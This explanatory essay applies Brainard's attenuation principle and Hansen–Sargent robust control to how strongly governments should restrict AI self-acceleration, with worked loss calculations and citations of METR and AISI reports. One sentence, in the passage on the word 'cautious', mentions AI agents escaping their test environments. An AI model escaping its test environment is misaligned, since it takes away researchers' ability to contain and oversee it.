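# Brainard Attenuation and Robust Control as Guides to Government Responses to AI Self-Acceleration

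## The policy problem in its simplest form

Brainard attenuation and robust control are two ideas from monetary economics about how hard a policymaker should act on a poorly understood problem. William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) introduced attenuation, showing that a policymaker who is unsure how well a policy works should, under certain conditions, use less of it. Robust control, which economists borrowed from engineering, means choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad when one's model of the world may be wrong. In early monetary applications, this mostly meant stronger action. Governments now face a decision with the same structure. There are signs, some strong and some doubtful, that AI is speeding up its own development, and ministers must decide how hard to act on them.

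AI self-acceleration means that AI systems help build better AI systems, making progress faster than people could alone. If the better systems then take over more of the work, the process feeds itself. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which each system builds its successor without human help. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider the same possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

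The evidence on AI self-acceleration is inconclusive. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. At the end of the month the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister that using AI in AI research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), they also conceded that they did not know when or by how much. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in turn that AI could soon operate without human control and called for urgent international agreement (Woollacott, 2026).

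A government that wants to respond has many options. It can back voluntary standards, which AISI plans to draft for monitoring advanced models and for openness about automated research. It can require companies to report how much of their research AI does, or send in outside auditors. It can cap the computing power a company may use, or order a pause.

### The gap, the action and the loss

Economists strip a decision like this down to one equation. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, a 2009 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, sets it out for a central bank. With the letters changed slightly, it reads:

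y = x − ku + noise

The gap, x, is how much the pace of AI progress exceeds the pace safeguards can match. Restriction strength, u, is the size of the government's action. The effect coefficient, k, is how much of the gap one unit of restriction closes on average. The noise is the combined effect of events after the government acts that it could not foresee, such as a rival laboratory's breakthrough or a shortage of chips, and it is zero on average. The outcome, y, is the gap that remains after the restriction and the noise, and the government wants it to be zero.

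In the original monetary setting, x is how far inflation or output is expected to miss its target, and u is the change in the interest rate. If a central bank expects inflation to overshoot its target by one percentage point, and believes each one-point rate increase lowers inflation by half a point, then x = 1 and k = 0.5, so it raises the rate by two points.

The model fits AI less well than it fits monetary policy. Central banks have price indices, but nobody has a way to measure x, and people disagree even about what to measure. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, a fair question given that developers have long used AI to improve AI. A single number for u is also a crude stand-in for the menu above. Reporting duties belong at its low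 end and a pause at its high end, but reporting duties help mostly by improving the government's knowledge of x, an effect the equation leaves out.

The loss is y², so it grows faster than the gap: a remaining gap of 2 gives a loss of 4, and a remaining gap of 4 gives a loss of 16. Misses of the same size in either direction give the same loss. If y is positive, AI is ahead of the safeguards. If y is negative, the government has held AI back further than the safeguards required, and people go without useful systems for no gain in safety. AISI's leaders worry about positive y. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, is largely about negative y. The essayist supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development, but fears that dread of recursive self-improvement will lead to bans on AI progress in fields such as biomedicine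 and to neglect of economic growth and national security. Many people would weigh the two errors unequally, but the squared loss assumes they are equally bad.

Suppose x = 10, k = 1, and the government knows both numbers. Then u = 10 closes the gap exactly. In general, the best action is u = x/k. This is the certainty benchmark, the best response if the government were certain that every unknown equaled its average value.

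### Why some uncertainty changes nothing

Noise does not change the answer in this model. Even though the government cannot foresee the outcome, it has no reason to hold back or leave a margin. Suppose the noise is equally likely to add 3 to the remaining gap or subtract 3 from it.

| Restriction strength u | Average remaining gap | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
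| 0 | 10 | 100 | 109 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 34 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | −2 | 4 | 13 |
| 15 | −5 | 25 | 34 |

The noise adds 9 to every row, so the ranking of the rows stays as it was. The algebra is short. The average of y² is

(x − ku)² + 2(x − ku) × (average noise) + (average squared noise)

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. The last term is the variance of the noise, which does not depend on u. The government's choice therefore affects only (x − ku)², which is zero when u = x/k. Noise that only adds to the outcome makes the policymaker worse off but does not change the best action, a property economists call certainty equivalence.

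The same reasoning applies when the size of the gap is uncertain, which is closer to the problem a minister actually faces. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0, because the reported speed-up is a measurement artefact, or 20, because it is real. The average is 10, so the benchmark is still u = 10. This choice is certain to miss by 10 in one direction or the other, for a loss of 100, but it still has the lowest expected loss. Doing nothing gives a loss of 0 or 400, which averages 200, and so does u = 20. An inquiry that settled the question beforehand would eliminate the whole loss of 100, which is the best case for reporting duties in so simple a model.

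Certainty equivalence also holds when the policymaker acts repeatedly. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) considers decisions over several periods, where the policymaker needs a strategy, meaning a rule for choosing each action from the information available at the time. Hansen and Sargent's *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (2004) credits the principle to Theil and Herbert Simon and describes it as a two-step procedure. The policymaker first solves the problem as if the future were known, then replaces the unknown values with the best available forecasts.

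The result needs strong assumptions, though. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a discussion paper of the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists a squared loss, a linear economy, and a policymaker who knows the economy's structure. Without these assumptions, the noise can matter a good deal. For example, someone who fears runaway AI more than lost medicines might assign a positive y four times the loss of a negative y of the same size. With no noise, the best action is still u = 10. With noise of plus or minus 3, it rises to 11.8 because the government now guards against the worse error.

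### Attenuated, amplified and "cautious"

An attenuated response is weaker than the certainty benchmark, and an amplified response is stronger. With x = 10 and k = 1, the benchmark is u = 10, so u = 7 is attenuated and u = 13 is amplified. Both terms describe a response's strength relative to the benchmark, not its absolute size. If the gap were 40, a restriction of 30 would be attenuated, yet more than twice as strong as the amplified response to a gap of 10.

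The word "cautious" can be misleading here. Economists often call an attenuated policy gradual, and Barlevy remarks that gradualism has come to be seen as caution, so a cautious central banker is one who moves the interest rate a little. In AI debates, "cautious" usually means the opposite. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes researchers who grew more worried after AI agents escaped their test environments and responded by calling for a slowdown. Most people would call that position cautious, but in the notation above the researchers are asking for a large u.

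The two usages of "caution" differ over which act is dangerous. A central banker sees a rate change as the intervention with uncertain consequences, and leaving the rate alone as the safe course. Many AI safety advocates see building more powerful AI as the intervention, and restriction as holding still. An official who asks for "a cautious approach" to AI self-acceleration could therefore receive opposite recommendations from two advisers who both believe they have complied.

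### Risk and ambiguity

In the example with a gap of 0 or 20, the government faced risk, which is uncertainty with known probabilities. Under ambiguity, no single set of probabilities can be assigned. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that numerical probabilities do not apply when a decision-maker lacks statistics on similar events or when the event is in some sense unique. AI self-acceleration fits that description fairly well.

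Many decision theorists rejected Knight's distinction. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage argued that a person's bets reveal their probabilities. They reasoned that someone who prefers to stake a prize on one event rather than another must think that event more likely. If the bets are consistent enough, an observer can work out probabilities for every event, and nothing is left in Knight's category of events without probabilities. In reply, Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not bet that way and do not wish to.

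Ellsberg's simplest example has two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an undisclosed ratio. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. Ellsberg observed that no probabilities fit this pair of preferences. The first implies that red is more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, and the second implies the same for black. But the probabilities of red and black must add up to one in each urn, so both colours cannot be more likely in Urn II.

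Some people are indifferent between the urns, and a small minority prefer the unknown one. The economist Howard Raiffa concluded that people need more training in consistent choice. But when Ellsberg gave Savage such choices, Savage broke his own axioms too. Ellsberg described the common pattern as conservative, in that people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, even though they do not expect it.

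A government assessing AI self-acceleration is drawing from something like Urn I after glimpsing a few balls. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and relied on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV. Outsiders have the resulting estimate but cannot check it, and METR itself attaches wide uncertainty to the share it credits to AI.

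Someone willing to put probabilities on the possibilities anyway can use the expected-loss rule, as every calculation above did, and select the action with the lowest probability-weighted loss. Otherwise, the usual candidate is the minimax rule, which selects the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the government knows only that the gap lies between 0 and 20, and k = 1, the worst loss from any u is the larger of u² and (20 − u)². The two are equal at u = 10, so minimax happens to give the same answer as even odds did. If the top of the range rises to 40, minimax gives u = 20, however improbable a gap of 40 may be, because the rule uses only the ends of the range.

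### Two traditions and their quarrel

Brainard used the expected-loss rule and considered a policymaker who is unsure of k, the effect of the policy. Central bankers concluded from his work that such a policymaker should respond less strongly. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, calls this Brainard's principle of attenuation and remarks that any discussion of monetary policy under uncertainty soon arrives at it.

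In robust control, Hansen and Sargent describe a decision-maker who more or less trusts one model, suspects that the truth lies somewhere near it, and declines to put probabilities on the alternatives. He chooses the policy that does best under the worst of those models. When economists first applied this approach to interest rates, several, including Thomas Sargent, found that uncertainty should make the policymaker respond more strongly. Barlevy suspects that this conflict with Brainard's case for attenuation helps explain why some monetary policy circles were lukewarm about robust control.

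With x = 10 and k = 1, an adviser following Brainard would recommend a response below 10, while one following the early robust-control papers might well recommend a response above 10, and both would cite uncertainty. Barlevy argues that the comparison is misleading because Brainard's policymaker was unsure how well the policy worked, while Sargent's was unsure how long a disturbance would last. In the notation for AI, Sargent's uncertainty is about the feedback coefficient ρ, the factor by which a gap multiplies in one period if left alone. A gap of 10 shrinks to 5 by the next period at ρ = 0.5 and grows to 15 at ρ = 1.5. A government facing AI self-acceleration has both kinds of uncertainty, since it is unsure how much an audit or a cap on computing power would slow a laboratory, and unsure whether the gap would fade or grow if it did nothing.

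## Why an uncertain policy effect calls for a weaker response

Unlike the government in the examples so far, Brainard's policymaker does not know exactly what a restriction will do. Suppose a minister believes that one unit of restriction, say a tighter cap on computing power, closes one unit of the gap on average. It might close only half a unit, because laboratories learn to do more with fewer chips, or one and a half, because they need the chips more than anyone realised. Each extra unit of restriction narrows the gap further on average but makes the result harder to predict.

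### The derivation

The variance σ² is the average squared distance between the true effect of one unit of restriction and its average, k, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, gives a typical size for that distance. The policymaker knows k and σ but not the true effect. If the true effect is unrelated to the noise, the expected loss is

(x − ku)² + σ²u² + (average squared noise)

The first term is the square of the average remaining gap. The second term, which is new, is the variance that the restriction itself adds to the outcome. It grows with the square of u because an error about the effect of one unit is repeated for every unit. As before, the third term does not affect the choice.

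Raising u slightly reduces the first term at the rate 2k(x − ku) and increases the second at the rate 2σ²u. At the best action the two rates are equal, so k(x − ku) = σ²u, which rearranges to

u = kx/(k² + σ²)

With x = 10 and k = 1, the formula gives 10 when σ = 0 (the certainty benchmark), 8 when σ = 0.5, and 5 when σ = 1.

The result can be checked by hand with a true effect that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives σ = 0.5. A restriction of 10 then closes either 5 or 15 of the gap, so it misses by 5 either way, for a loss of 25. A restriction of 8 closes either 4 or 12, which leaves 6 or −2. The losses are 36 and 4, and they average 20. Compared with the stronger restriction, the weaker one has a loss 11 higher if the effect is 0.5 but 21 lower if the effect is 1.5.

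| Restriction strength u | Average remaining gap | Average loss, σ = 0.5 | Average loss, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 31.25 | 50 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 68 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 12 | −2 | 40 | 148 |

(The table leaves out the noise.)

Some attenuation is always worthwhile here because a small average gap adds very little to the squared loss. With σ = 0.5, cutting the restriction from 10 to 9 raises the squared average gap from 0 to 1 but lowers the added variance from 25 to 20.25. Cutting from 9 to 8 adds 3 to the squared gap and removes 4.25 from the variance, while cutting from 8 to 7 would add 5 and remove only 3.75. With σ = 1, the added variance is so large that the benchmark restriction of 10 does no better than no restriction.

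The degree of attenuation depends only on how large σ is relative to k. On average, the best action closes a share k²/(k² + σ²) of the gap. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams 2013), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, expresses this in terms of the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard deviation. At a t-statistic of 2 the best response is 80% of the benchmark, so a government facing a gap of 40 with σ = 0.5 should choose a restriction of 32. At a t-statistic of 1 the best response is still 50% of the benchmark, even though researchers would not normally claim on that evidence that the policy works at all. Williams stresses that uncertainty is no argument for inaction.

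Critics thought the Federal Reserve too timid because its own forecasts showed unemployment staying high and inflation staying low. Williams replied that such forecasts do not prove that policy was too weak, because a policymaker who attenuates correctly still expects to miss the target. Likewise, a government could restrict AI by the right amount and still forecast that progress would outrun safeguards. In the example with σ = 0.5, the best policy leaves an expected gap of 2.

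Uncertainty about the gap alone still does not change the response. The case for attenuation does not depend entirely on known probabilities, since Barlevy finds that the minimax rule also weakens the response in this setting.

### When the effect and the noise move together

The derivation assumed that the true effect was unrelated to the noise. Brainard also considered what happens when they are related, which economists measure by the covariance, c. It is positive when the restriction tends to work better than average at the same times as unforeseen events push the gap up. The expected loss then has an extra term, −2cu, because the restriction offsets some of the noise, and the best action becomes

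u = (kx + c)/(k² + σ²)

With x = 10, k = 1, σ = 0.5 and c = 3, the best restriction is 10.4, which is stronger than the benchmark. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, events lower the gap to 4 and each unit of restriction closes 0.5. In the second, events raise the gap to 16 and each unit closes 1.5. A restriction of 8 leaves gaps of 0 and 4, for an average loss (the squared gap) of 8. A restriction of 10.4 leaves gaps of −1.2 and 0.4, for an average loss of 0.8. Holding back gains little here because the policy works better when the gap is larger.

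The response exceeds the benchmark only if c is greater than σ²x/k, which is 2.5 in this example. A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so c = 3 with σ = 0.5 requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 6, more than half the size of the gap. A negative covariance calls for more attenuation, with a response of 5.6 when c = −3.

In monetary policy, such a link can arise when the same unknown number affects both the damage from a shock and the effect of the policy response. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, Banque de France working paper, 2020) gives the example of how strongly inflation responds to demand. If it responds more strongly than expected, an unforeseen rise in demand does more damage, and an interest-rate increase that reduces demand does more good. For AI, the link could be positive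 or negative. A cap on computing power would be more effective if progress outran forecasts because laboratories were using far more chips, and less effective if it did so because new algorithms needed fewer.

### What the response moves towards

Attenuation is a shift from the benchmark toward the action with the least uncertain outcome. With covariance included, the variance of the outcome is σ²u² − 2cu plus the variance of the noise. This total is smallest at u = c/σ², which is 12 in the example. The best action is a weighted average of the benchmark and this least uncertain action, with weights k²/(k² + σ²) and σ²/(k² + σ²). Here the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the best action is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4. When c = 0, the least uncertain action is to do nothing, which is why the basic formula always weakens the response.

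In a passage that Dupraz and colleagues quote, Brainard warned that the gap in his argument runs from the point where the outcome varies least to the action that would hit the target on average, not from wherever policy stood last period. Dupraz and colleagues point out that a central bank could reasonably place the least uncertain point at the long-run normal interest rate, where it has the most experience, or at the rate it set most recently, which can be far from the normal rate.

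For a government considering AI restrictions, inaction usually has the least uncertain effects, because nobody has much experience with restrictions. But suppose a country had kept a licensing regime of strength 15 for years and understood its effects well. If new evidence lowered the benchmark to 10, the same weights would give 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. By Brainard's reasoning, the restriction should then be stronger than the benchmark, because the government would be less certain about the effects of relaxing the existing regime.

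The dispute over the word "cautious" then becomes a question of which policy makes outcomes most predictable. An advocate who regards restriction as holding still is in effect claiming that outcomes are most predictable under a strong restriction, and if that is correct, Brainard's formula supports the advocate. An opponent who thinks outcomes are most predictable under current policy can accept the same formula and reach the opposite conclusion. Uncertainty about how fast AI will progress does not settle the disagreement, because it matters here only to the extent that a restriction would reduce it.

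### Several instruments

When policy effects are certain, a policymaker with one target needs only one instrument. Brainard found that when effects are uncertain, the policymaker should in general use every available instrument, even for a single target. The reason resembles the case for a diversified portfolio. If the government uses two measures and its errors about their effects are independent, one will sometimes do better than expected when the other does worse.

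Suppose there are n measures, each with average effect k and standard deviation σ, and all the errors are independent. Each measure should then have strength kx/(nk² + σ²), and together they close a share nk²/(nk² + σ²) of the gap. With x = 10, k = 1 and σ = 0.5:

| Number of measures | Strength of each | Share of gap closed on average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80% | 20 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 89% | 11.1 |
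| 4 | 2.4 | 94% | 5.9 |

A government with four independent measures can therefore respond almost as strongly as if it were certain, while using each measure lightly. Combining measures helps even when some are less predictable than others. If one has σ = 0.5 and another σ = 1, the best mix uses them at strengths of 6.7 and 1.7 respectively.

The benefit of using several measures depends on their uncertainties being independent. Williams analyses a central bank with two instruments, the short-term interest rate and purchases of assets such as government bonds. In his model both work through the same uncertain channel, and asset purchases carry a further uncertainty of their own. Adding asset purchases therefore increases risk without offsetting any, so the bank should use only the interest rate until it reaches its limit at zero, and then buy assets, but fewer than it would if it were sure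 of their effect. Measures against AI self-acceleration could have the same problem. A cap on computing power, an export control on chips and a limit on the size of training runs all rely on the assumption that progress needs a great deal of computing. If that assumption is wrong, all three will be less effective than expected, and combining them will give little protection.

### From theorem to working rule

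Brainard's result reached central banks mainly through Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s and later wrote a book about the experience. He advised policymakers to work out the policy change that would hit the target and then do less. Dupraz and colleagues credit Blinder with making the result known and with its current interpretation as a reason for doing less. Blinder knew that Brainard had found exceptions, but he wrote that his intuition told him the principle was wiser in practice than the mathematics could support, and that it was never far from his mind in office. Barlevy objects that people misleadingly cite the result as a general rule for any kind of uncertainty.

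Later central bankers put Brainard's advice in everyday terms. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended starting with "a somewhat smaller dose" when unsure of a medicine's potency. Mario Draghi, as president of the European Central Bank, said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." Powell's smaller dose is a weaker response, while Draghi's tiny steps are a slower one that may eventually be as strong as the benchmark. Economists call the slower approach gradualism. Brainard's model does not by itself justify it, because the policymaker in the model acts only once.

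Attenuation does spread a response over time to some extent. In the Bank of England article *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999) point out that a policymaker who leaves part of a disturbance in place must deal with the remainder in the next period. If a restriction of 8 leaves an average gap of 2, and that gap stays the same, the government will add 1.6 in the next period.

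Sack (1998), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and Gradual Monetary Policy*, tries to explain why the Federal Reserve changes interest rates gradually. Between 1987 and 1997, when conditions called for a lasting change in its interest rate, the Fed made only 37% of the change in the first quarter and took five quarters to make 90% of it. Sack notes that Brainard took the least uncertain action as given, and he explains where it comes from. In his model, the central bank does not know whether its policy is highly or only slightly effective, but it has seen how the economy behaved at the most recent interest rate. Both possibilities fit that observation, but their predictions diverge as the bank moves further from that rate, so the least uncertain action is always to leave the rate unchanged.

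This turns attenuation into a series of steps. If a lasting gap has a benchmark of 10, σ = 1, and the current action is always the least uncertain one, a government that starts with no restriction moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, covering half the remaining distance each time. Economists call this pattern partial adjustment, and Startz (2003), in *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model*, derives it as the best policy in the simplest version of a multi-period Brainard model. In Sack's model the bank also learns from each step, so it can act more boldly later.

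The chance to learn is also a reason to avoid very small steps. In Sack's simplest case, the chance of discovering the true effect is proportional to the size of the move. Suppose a unit of restriction closes either 0.5 or 1.5 units of the gap, and noise is equally likely to take any value between −3 and 3. A move of 1 then reveals the true effect one time in six, a move of 3 reveals it half the time, and a move of 6 always reveals it. A token restriction on AI would therefore teach a government little about whether stronger ones would work. Sack acknowledges this incentive to experiment, but leaves it out of his main model and argues that it need not outweigh the risk of a large move. His steps also take time, which does harm only if the gap is growing.

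### When people expect a weak response

In Brainard's model, nobody reacts to how the policymaker usually behaves. Inflation is different, because firms that expect prices to rise faster raise their own prices faster. Dupraz and colleagues add one term to Brainard's model, the inflation that firms expect, and show that it can make attenuation fail.

Suppose everyone knows that inflation will exceed its target by 10 if the central bank does nothing, and that k = 1 and σ = 0.5. (The numbers are exaggerated to match the earlier examples.) The bank plans a rate increase of 8, which would leave inflation 2 above target. Firms anticipate this and build the extra 2 into their prices, which widens the gap the bank faces to 12. The bank now prefers an increase of 9.6, which would leave inflation 2.4 above target. Firms expect that too, and the gap widens to 12.4. The process settles with a gap of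 12.5, a rate increase of 10 and inflation 2.5 above target.

The bank then raises rates exactly as much as in the certainty benchmark but still misses its target by more than the 2 it was willing to accept. Its expected loss is 31.25, compared with 25 if it had ignored its uncertainty and firms had known that it would. With σ = 1, the bank again raises rates by 10, but inflation ends up 10 above target, as large a miss as the original gap. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias.

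The bias arises only if the bank decides afresh each time, taking expectations as given, which economists call acting under discretion. Attenuation is then the bank's best choice, because firms have already formed their expectations. A bank that could commit in advance would promise the full increase of 10, so firms would expect inflation on target and the average miss would be zero. Dupraz and colleagues suggest that a society whose central bank cannot make binding promises should appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does.

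Firms must also foresee the problem. If it surprises them, they cannot have built the bank's weak response into their prices, so the bank raises rates by 8 and misses by 2, as Brainard's formula implies. Even a bank that could commit to a policy in advance would attenuate in that case. If firms foresee 6 of the gap but not the other 4, the bank responds in full to the 6 and at 80% to the 4, for a total of 9.2.

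How completely attenuation fails depends on how expectations affect prices. The example uses an old model in which inflation rises one for one with what firms expected in the previous period. Dupraz and colleagues also try the New Keynesian model, now more common, in which prices depend on expected future inflation. Some attenuation survives there, but less the longer the disturbance lasts. If it lasts a single period, the bank can move rates by the full 20% less than the benchmark. If 95% of it carries over from each quarter to the next, the bank moves only about 1.5% less by their formula, assuming that firms give next quarter's inflation a weight of 0.99. In a third version, firms update their information only about once a year. The bank can attenuate at first, but must eventually move as far as it would have if it had ignored uncertainty, and inflation stays further from target.

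Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), a plain-language summary of the research, explains that central banks are still wise to attenuate as long as people do not anticipate a systematic under-reaction. It adds that the model is too stylised to estimate how much harm the bias does in practice. Brainard's advice therefore holds for unforeseen disturbances and for gaps that do not depend on what people expect the policymaker to do. AI self-acceleration is largely foreseen by now, so the second condition matters more for a government. That condition would fail if developers sped up their work because they expected a weak restriction.

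## Why fear of a wrong model can call for a stronger response

To use Brainard's formula, a government needs values for k and σ, and it must trust the model they belong to. Suppose its advisers estimate the gap at 10 using a model built from a few years of patchy data, and they suspect the model is wrong in ways they cannot list. They cannot assign probabilities to errors they have not thought of, so they cannot calculate an expected loss.

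The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the minimax rule for such cases in 1950. Barlevy (2010) illustrates it in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* with a puzzle by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker walks one mile into a forest from a straight road, naps, and wakes not knowing which way he came. He could walk a mile in any direction and then follow a circle around his resting place, reaching the road in at most 7.28 miles. Bellman suggested looking for the path that minimizes the longest distance the hiker might have to walk, and Isbell found one that never takes more than about 6.40 miles.

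The hiker needs no probabilities, but he knows all the possibilities, since the road must touch the circle somewhere. A government that doubts its model doesn't know all the ways the model could be wrong. If it allowed the gap between the model and the truth to be any size, the worst case would be infinitely bad whatever it did. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's method is largely a way of deciding which possibilities to consider.

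### A trusted model and an imagined opponent

Robust control came from engineering. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) recounts that economists borrowed the mathematics of control theory in the 1970s, when it still assumed that the designer had the right model. Engineers were then discovering that policies designed on that assumption sometimes performed much worse than they should. They began designing policies to work across a set of models close to the main one, and Hansen and Sargent later brought this approach into economics.

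The decision-maker surrounds his trusted model with alternatives that differ from it by modest errors. He then imagines an opponent who chooses among them to do the most damage, subject to a penalty that rises with the chosen model's distance from the trusted one. The robust policy does best against this opponent. Hansen and Sargent stress that the opponent is only a computational device. In the AI case, he represents the advisers' doubts about their own model, not a hostile state or a laboratory trying to evade the rules.

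Hansen and Sargent measure an alternative model's distance from the trusted model by relative entropy. For each possible outcome, they divide the probability under the alternative by the probability under the trusted model and take the logarithm. Relative entropy is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the alternative's probabilities. If the trusted model gives a 50% chance that AI progress will speed up next year and an alternative gives 75%, the relative entropy is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13. An alternative that gives 90% has a relative entropy of about 0.37, and one that agrees with the trusted model has a relative entropy of zero.

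If an alternative allows an event that has zero probability under the trusted model, the ratio is infinite, and Hansen and Sargent exclude that alternative. The method therefore protects against misjudged probabilities, but not against a scenario that the advisers' model rules out completely.

When the noise is normally distributed, an alternative that shifts its average from zero to w has a relative entropy of w² divided by twice the noise's variance. The opponent's penalty is therefore proportional to w² and scales with the parameter θ. If θ is infinite, the opponent leaves the average at zero and the decision-maker solves the ordinary problem. A lower θ means more fear that the model is wrong.

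### One period with an opponent

Let k = 1, and let the opponent add a distortion w to the gap, so that the outcome is

y = x + w − u + noise

Suppose also that acting is costly. The government pays λu² for a restriction of strength u, which covers things like enforcement and lost research. Leaving out the noise, which adds only a constant, the government wants to make the following expression small and the opponent wants to make it large:

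(x + w − u)² + λu² − θw²

The opponent moves w until a little more would add as much to his penalty as to the government's loss, which happens when x + w − u = θw, or w = (x − u)/(θ − 1). This requires θ to be above 1. At lower values, the penalty never grows fast enough to offset the added loss, so the opponent can make the loss as large as he likes.

Substituting this w back in, the first and last terms combine into M(x − u)², where M = θ/(θ − 1). Fear of a wrong model therefore acts like a heavier weight on whatever gap the government leaves open. The best action is

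u = Mx/(M + λ)

With x = 10 and λ = 1:

| θ | M | Best restriction u | Distortion w the opponent picks | Gap the government prepares for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

Because restriction now adds to the loss, the certainty benchmark is 5 instead of 10. Both robust responses are stronger than that, but they never exceed 10. As θ falls towards 1, M grows without limit and u approaches the value that would close the whole gap under the trusted model.

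Fear of a wrong model amplifies the response only when acting is costly. If λ = 0, the formula gives u = x for every θ, so the government closes the whole gap of 10. If the opponent then adds w, he raises the loss by w² but incurs a larger penalty of θw². He could push the gap up or down for the same penalty, so the trusted estimate is still the safest target, just as 10 was when the gap could lie anywhere between 0 and 20. When acting is costly, the government leaves part of the gap open, and the opponent does the most damage by widening it. The larger the gap left open, the further he pushes, which gives the government a reason to leave less of it open.

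This protection has a drawback. The next table shows the loss, including the burden of acting, for the three restrictions when the true gap differs from the trusted estimate of 10.

| True gap | u = 5 | u = 6.7 | u = 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 47 | 81 |
| 10 | 50 | 56 | 72 |
| 13.3 | 94 | 89 | 94 |
| 16.7 | 161 | 144 | 139 |

The unafraid government's restriction of 5 is best if the model is right, and its advantage over 6.7 is larger if the model exaggerates the gap. The restriction of 6.7 does better once the true gap is above about 11.7. Hansen and Sargent found a similar pattern in the economist Laurence Ball's model of a small open economy. Their robust interest-rate rules did worse than the ordinary rule when Ball's model was correct and better when it was wrong enough.

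As the last column of the first table shows, a robust policy can also be understood as the ordinary response to a more pessimistic estimate of the gap. A government with no fear of error that believed the gap averaged 13.3 would choose half of that, or 6.7, as the fearful government does at θ = 2. Hansen and Sargent's later paper on certainty equivalence shows that this also holds for decisions over many periods. The robust policymaker follows the same two steps as under ordinary certainty equivalence, but forecasts with a deliberately pessimistic model.

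Noise now affects the best action because it makes model errors harder to detect. Under ordinary certainty equivalence, it would have no effect. If the penalty per unit of relative entropy stays the same and the noise variance rises by 60%, θ falls from 2 to 1.25, and the best restriction rises from 6.7 to 8.3.

### How much fear the data allow

So far the government has been free to choose θ, and could use that freedom to justify any restriction between 5 and 10. Hansen and Sargent limit the choice with detection-error probabilities. Suppose a statistician knows that one of two models produced a set of data, considers them equally likely beforehand, and picks the one that fits better. The detection-error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one. It is 50% when the models are identical and approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart. If a worst case has a high detection-error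 probability, the decision-maker could easily have overlooked it.

Hansen and Sargent assumed 147 observations for Ball's model. At θ = 25, a statistician with that much data would still confuse Ball's model with the worst case a quarter of the time, so they considered it reasonable for a central bank to guard against errors of that size. (Values of θ are not comparable across models, so 25 here does not mean less fear than 2 in the one-period example.) Their handbook chapter, Hansen and Sargent (2010), *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommends the same test for keeping the amount of robustness plausible.

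In the one-period example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 6 and the government has seen four outcomes, each with the same possible distortion. The detection-error probability is 29% for the worst case at θ = 2 and 13% for the worst case at θ = 1.25. After sixteen outcomes, these probabilities fall to 13% and 1%. A government that takes seriously any model with a detection-error probability above 10% could justify a restriction of 8.3 after four outcomes, but only about 6.7 after sixteen. Evidence that fits the trusted model therefore moves the response back towards the benchmark.

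The test shows only whether someone could tell the models apart using past data, not whether the alternative is likely. It also rules out little when data are scarce. A government with a handful of observations on AI self-acceleration could defend almost any θ, so it would have to choose its worst case on grounds other than statistics.

### What happened in models of the US economy

In Ball's model, the robust central bank responds more strongly because the opponent does the most damage by making shocks last longer than the model implies. Barlevy notes that some readers took the stronger responses in early studies to be a general property of robustness. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in 2007 that concern about worst cases might make the best response to shocks stronger.

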